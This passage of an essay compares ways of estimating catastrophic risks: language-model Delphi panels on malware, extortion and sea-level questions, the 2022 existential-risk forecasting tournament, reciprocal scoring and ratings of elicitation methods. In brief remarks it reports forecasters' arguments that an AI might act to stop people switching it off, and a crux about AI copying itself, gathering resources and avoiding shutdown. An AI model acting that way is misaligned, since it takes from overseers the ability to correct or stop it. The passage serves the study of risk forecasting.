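On the malware question, the GPT-5.1 panel's averages differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher figures, which differed from Group A's by an average of 12.8 points. Agreement with Group A is weak evidence of accuracy, since Group B may have been right.

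The extortion study shows what happens when the estimates are multiplied. These are the final medians for the most capable AI, and the last column multiplies them:

| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

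Opus 4.1's median for the first step is about six times the human panel's, and its median for the second is a little over twice as high. Multiplied together, they make its overall estimate 13 times the human one. In the other test, Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, gave a lower estimate than the same human panel. The two tests used different prompts and procedures, but a government that bought a single simulated panel could not tell whether its estimates were higher or lower than a human panel's would be.

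The written reasons did not explain the gap. Both panels mentioned limits such as police action and a shortage of victims at about the same rate, but reached very different estimates. The kinds of argument used in the human and simulated rationales explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in the estimates, after accounting for the panel and the question. A sensible rationale from a simulated expert is therefore little evidence that the estimate is sensible.

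The disagreement over the size of ransoms had a clearer cause. The sheet said that 30 per cent of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Using the lower figure would count the 30 per cent twice if the risk model also multiplies by the share of victims who pay. When the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

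The original wording was ambiguous, and a simulated panel could be a cheap way to discover such problems before a human panel meets. But the second round made the mistake worse. The one Opus 4.1 panellist that had started with the higher figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its estimate and pointed out that the others were probably using a different definition. The pull toward the median that Dalkey described evidently affects language models too, and here it nearly eliminated one panel's only estimate based on the intended reading.

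The comparison with the sea-level panel covered only the 14 experts whose answer sheets were usable. For 2050 with strong warming, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, compared with 120 from the human panel. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure, Opus 4.1's was nearly equal to it, and the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Bamber's results were public before either model's training ended, so the models might have been able to recall them, but any recall did not make their answers match the human panel's.

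The researchers then gave the GPT-5.1 panel a few years of newer measurements, which were close to the earlier trend. Its estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent, including those for 2300. A facilitator can repeat an assessment like this whenever new data arrive, which would be impractical with 22 glaciologists. It is unclear whether a few ordinary years justify such a large cut for a date almost three centuries away, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

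### Five personas and one model

The average of several estimates is better than one mainly when their errors differ. If the errors all have the same variance, and any two have a correlation of ρ, then n estimates are worth:

effective number of independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.09 for five panellists and 1.11 for 5,000, so a facilitator gains almost nothing by creating thousands more copies.

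Nobody knows the correlation for questions about catastrophes, but the experiments suggest that personas don't reduce it much. Telling a language model that it has ten years' experience defending networks changes its style more than its information. In the extortion study's first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. On the malware question, replacing all five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas moved the average by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

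The five members of a human panel draw on evidence from five different careers, even if they have read the same papers. Five copies of one language model are closer to one expert giving five somewhat different answers, so their agreement shouldn't narrow the stated uncertainty. The researchers recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between different language models as signs of uncertainty, rather than the final spread.

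Mixing models from different companies helps, but they may have learned from much of the same text. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, when the human figure was almost twice that. Most members of both panels read the ransom question the same way.

Roland Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when simulated panellists' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's and had a positive bias. In 2025 Nikolaos Papakonstantinou and colleagues used language models in a Delphi to identify risks at a nuclear reactor. Listing risks may suit the models better, because one good suggestion can improve a list even if the other nine are repeats, and engineers can check each item.

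### From test scores to catastrophes

Estimating a benchmark score is much easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. The simulated panels could see how similar AI systems had scored, so much of the work was interpolation, which isn't possible for an unprecedented catastrophe because there are no similar cases. In one example, the researchers removed the names and descriptions, and a simulated expert still gave a reasonable answer by noticing that the scores rose in steps and filling the gap.

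The scores are also far from zero. Two of the benchmarks contain 40 tasks each, so the lowest possible success rate above zero on them is 2.5 per cent. As with the experiments on almanac questions, we can learn little about accuracy on risks below 1 per cent from an average error of 4.5 percentage points, and a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

The researchers describe passing the benchmark tests as a necessary condition for trusting a simulated panel on harder questions. A panel that passes may still fail on questions whose answers nobody can check, and the researchers' own comparisons give a reason to expect this. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human experts' when questions stayed near known starting values, but diverged from the experts' estimates and from each other as the questions moved further from the evidence.

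Researchers who split a catastrophe into steps can limit the problem by asking simulated experts only about steps that resemble the questions they were tested on, such as how often an AI system completes a well-defined task. Estimates for the other steps would have to come from human experts or measurements. But if an early step has a 40 per cent chance and the last has a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, nearly all the uncertainty lies in the last step, and a better estimate of the first will hardly change the total.

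## Delphi compared with forecasting tournaments on existential risk

Delphi panellists usually lose nothing if their estimates are wrong. In a forecasting tournament, people compete to predict the same events, and organisers score their accuracy and often pay the best forecasters. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard, but only if the answers will be known soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and long-run outcomes have few good short-term proxies.

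The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to adapt the format. According to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

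The tournament's participants argued directly with each other in written comments, and each team wrote its own summary of the arguments instead of relying on a facilitator's. Most participants saw only each other's usernames, so the tournament kept some of Delphi's anonymity. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for rationales that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

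### An eightfold gap

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
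| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as high. The groups were closer on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent) was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

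The medians hide large differences within each group. In an exchange in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the organisers says that the highest first-stage superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 21.9 per cent. In a group of 88, that answer alone would put the mean at about 0.25 per cent or more, some 2,500 times the group's final median. The 2025 Delphi study reported means, so comparing its figures with the tournament's medians is partly a comparison of two ways of combining estimates.

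Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, came to a very different view. According to a comment on the same page, its 13 members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the questions aren't equivalent, but people with good forecasting records evidently don't always give low estimates.

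The two groups' spending choices differed less than their forecasts. After the tournament, participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons. They may have thought that nuclear war was the bigger danger but that AI was more neglected.

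### Why few people changed their minds

The two groups argued for months, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. If each group had given the other's median as much weight as its own, both would have arrived at about 1.1 per cent for extinction from AI, which is halfway between their medians of 0.38 and 3 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

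Karger and colleagues suggest that people searched for evidence that confirmed their views, especially where they would not soon be proved wrong. They point out that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was. But people who correctly foresaw a slow build-up to a disaster would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones, so this pattern alone can't show bias.

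Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that a comment thread was suitable for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

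Readers also pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out, and that about 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many members of that movement consider AI a grave danger. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried, and more settled in their views, than AI experts in general.

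Some of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the gap shrank from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about what such an AI would do. In their team summaries, sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might act first to stop people from switching it off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

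Dalkey had found that panelists move their estimates toward the group median, but this largely didn't happen in the tournament. The final estimates still show how much the groups disagree, which a Delphi that pressed for consensus could have concealed. However, the main purpose of exchanging rationales is to bring out convincing evidence, and the tournament produced none that convinced either side.

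### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were experts in the field, while the sceptics, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent.

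Again, neither group moved substantially towards the other. These 22 people had agreed to concentrate on a single disagreement, so a lack of contact is a less convincing explanation for the tournament's result.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the leading cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close the gap between them by only about 5 per cent on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

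The groups' forecasts were closer when they covered a much longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how severe it would be. A Delphi questionnaire with only one date and one threshold can fail to show this.

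### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters an incentive to be accurate when nobody can observe the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to match them is to work out the right answer.

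They illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero, take 100 million from a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling, and the forecasters win only if all three answers match. They could all win by guessing zero. But if two of them know that the third, Anna, always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

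In early June 2021, the researchers recruited 1,479 people for a randomised experiment and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They analysed the answers of 1,284. A third of these people could win a prize for coming close to the outcome, a third for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

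| Group | Median error of best guess | Median error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the outcome. It did slightly but significantly worse when the researchers also counted the low and high percentiles, which matter most for rare disasters. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters used the method to rank policies against Covid-19 by how many deaths they would prevent. Karger and colleagues say the ranking stands up well in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country did not adopt.

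The superforecasters in the experiment were competing to be accurate about events less than four weeks away, so people who tried to match them were indirectly trying to be accurate too. On extinction by 2100, neither group's forecasts will ever be scored against the outcome. If both groups have read the same mistaken paper, they can match each other perfectly and win prizes for wrong forecasts.

The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* shows where this weakness enters. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so her best answer is a weighted average:

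answer = (α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from others) / (α + π)

If a forecaster believes the risk is 10 per cent, expects the others to say 1 per cent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will answer 3.25 per cent. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is correct on average, so that her own estimate is also her best guess of theirs. If everyone's information is biased by the same amount, all the answers share that bias and no one loses money because of it.

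Karger and colleagues acknowledge several such problems, including laziness, collusion and private information. They propose using large teams to address private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure, untranslated article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster who has read it should use it. This does not work for secrets, because a biologist who knows of an unpublished, dangerous experiment has no reason to expect the others to find out about it.

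The argument about Anna also assumes that people who work hard expect each other to reach the same answer. The tournament's experts and superforecasters worked for months, and their forecasts still differed by a factor of eight. The institute therefore asked participants to predict each group's forecasts separately, in addition to giving their own. This lets a dissenter state her real opinion without losing the prize, but the prize doesn't directly reward the accuracy of her own forecast.

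The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. Among the superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.088 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for the whole group. Among the AI experts, the medians were 0.24 per cent for the top fifth and 3 per cent for the whole group, though the top fifth was only five people.

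People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the typical one will find that view easier to predict. The result therefore may not mean that better judges worry less. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their advantage may have come from knowing each other.

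### The first questions to resolve

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
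|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone could have foreseen that improvement and still expected AI to be harmless.

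On climate technology, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. Experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were more accurate. They may have understood their field better, or, like the climate experts, they may have tended to expect rapid progress in their own field.

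Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did.

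The institute also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, even though Hadshar cites evidence that such scores correlate with short-term accuracy.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

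The institute is also running a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched in November 2025 with 339 experts and planned to survey roughly every month. Frequent surveys could show whether events change experts' minds when arguments had not. Beard and colleagues point out that when the same people are asked twice, a changed answer may reflect either new evidence or the lack of any firm basis for the first answer. Comparing the changes with events between surveys would help distinguish the two.

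The panel's first report also presented one set of forecasts as the probabilities of several scenarios for AI progress, although the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of that progress. A reader objected, in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that a candidate's predicted share of the vote is different from the chance of winning. Someone who is almost certain of a narrow victory might predict a 55 per cent share. The institute changed the wording.

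### How Beard, Rowe and Fox rate the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about the probability of existential hazards. They rated the methods behind these claims on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt and bias), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much it helps policymakers).

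| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation, including Delphi and IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Simple surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
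| Weighting experts by past performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |

Structured elicitation is the highest-rated way of using opinion. The two methods rated above it rely on models, which would have had little data on AI. Every source on AI risk that Beard and colleagues found relied on opinion, mostly from simple surveys, and they recommended a more structured method, such as Delphi. The 2025 study of 272 experts later used such a method.

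The ratings are informal judgements by three researchers. "Rigour" covers access to varied expertise, a suitable way of reaching a final judgement, and ease of updating, but not measured accuracy, so a Delphi could score well on all three and still give an estimate that is ten times too high.

The table also can't be used to choose between Delphi and the tournament, which came two years later. Beard and colleagues classify the selection of superforecasters as weighting by past performance, because it gives more weight to people with better records, but they classify superforecasters' training and teamwork as structured elicitation. They also note that superforecasters are less successful at predicting events more than a year ahead. The tournament combined selection with teamwork and added reciprocal scoring, which addresses one of their objections to prediction markets, that a market can't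 pay people who correctly bet on human extinction. One proposal they mention is to trade in something valuable in a disaster, such as places in a survival shelter.

### Specialists or tested forecasters

Delphi is the better method for covering many risks with people who know them in detail. The 2025 study had 120 specialists on dangerous AI capabilities alone, four times the number of AI experts who estimated extinction risk in the tournament. The study was also easier to finish, losing 21 per cent of its panel over three rounds, while the tournament is said to have lost about half its experts. Someone who can explain how an attack on a laboratory might succeed, but doesn't want to compete for months, is more likely to contribute to a Delphi than to a tournament.

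Tournaments are better at testing who can turn such explanations into accurate numbers. They also give participants a reason to think about evidence against their own view, although this did little to change minds in 2022. Their advantage is greatest on questions that resolve within a year or two. On questions about 2100, they rely on superforecasters' record, which comes from a different kind of question, and on reciprocal scoring, which can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

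A Delphi facilitator can use some of a tournament's methods without running one. She can add questions that will resolve within two years, pay for accuracy on those, and send the specialists' rationales to a separate group of superforecasters who answer the same questions. If the superforecasters' median probability is still a tenth of the specialists' after they read the rationales, she should report both.
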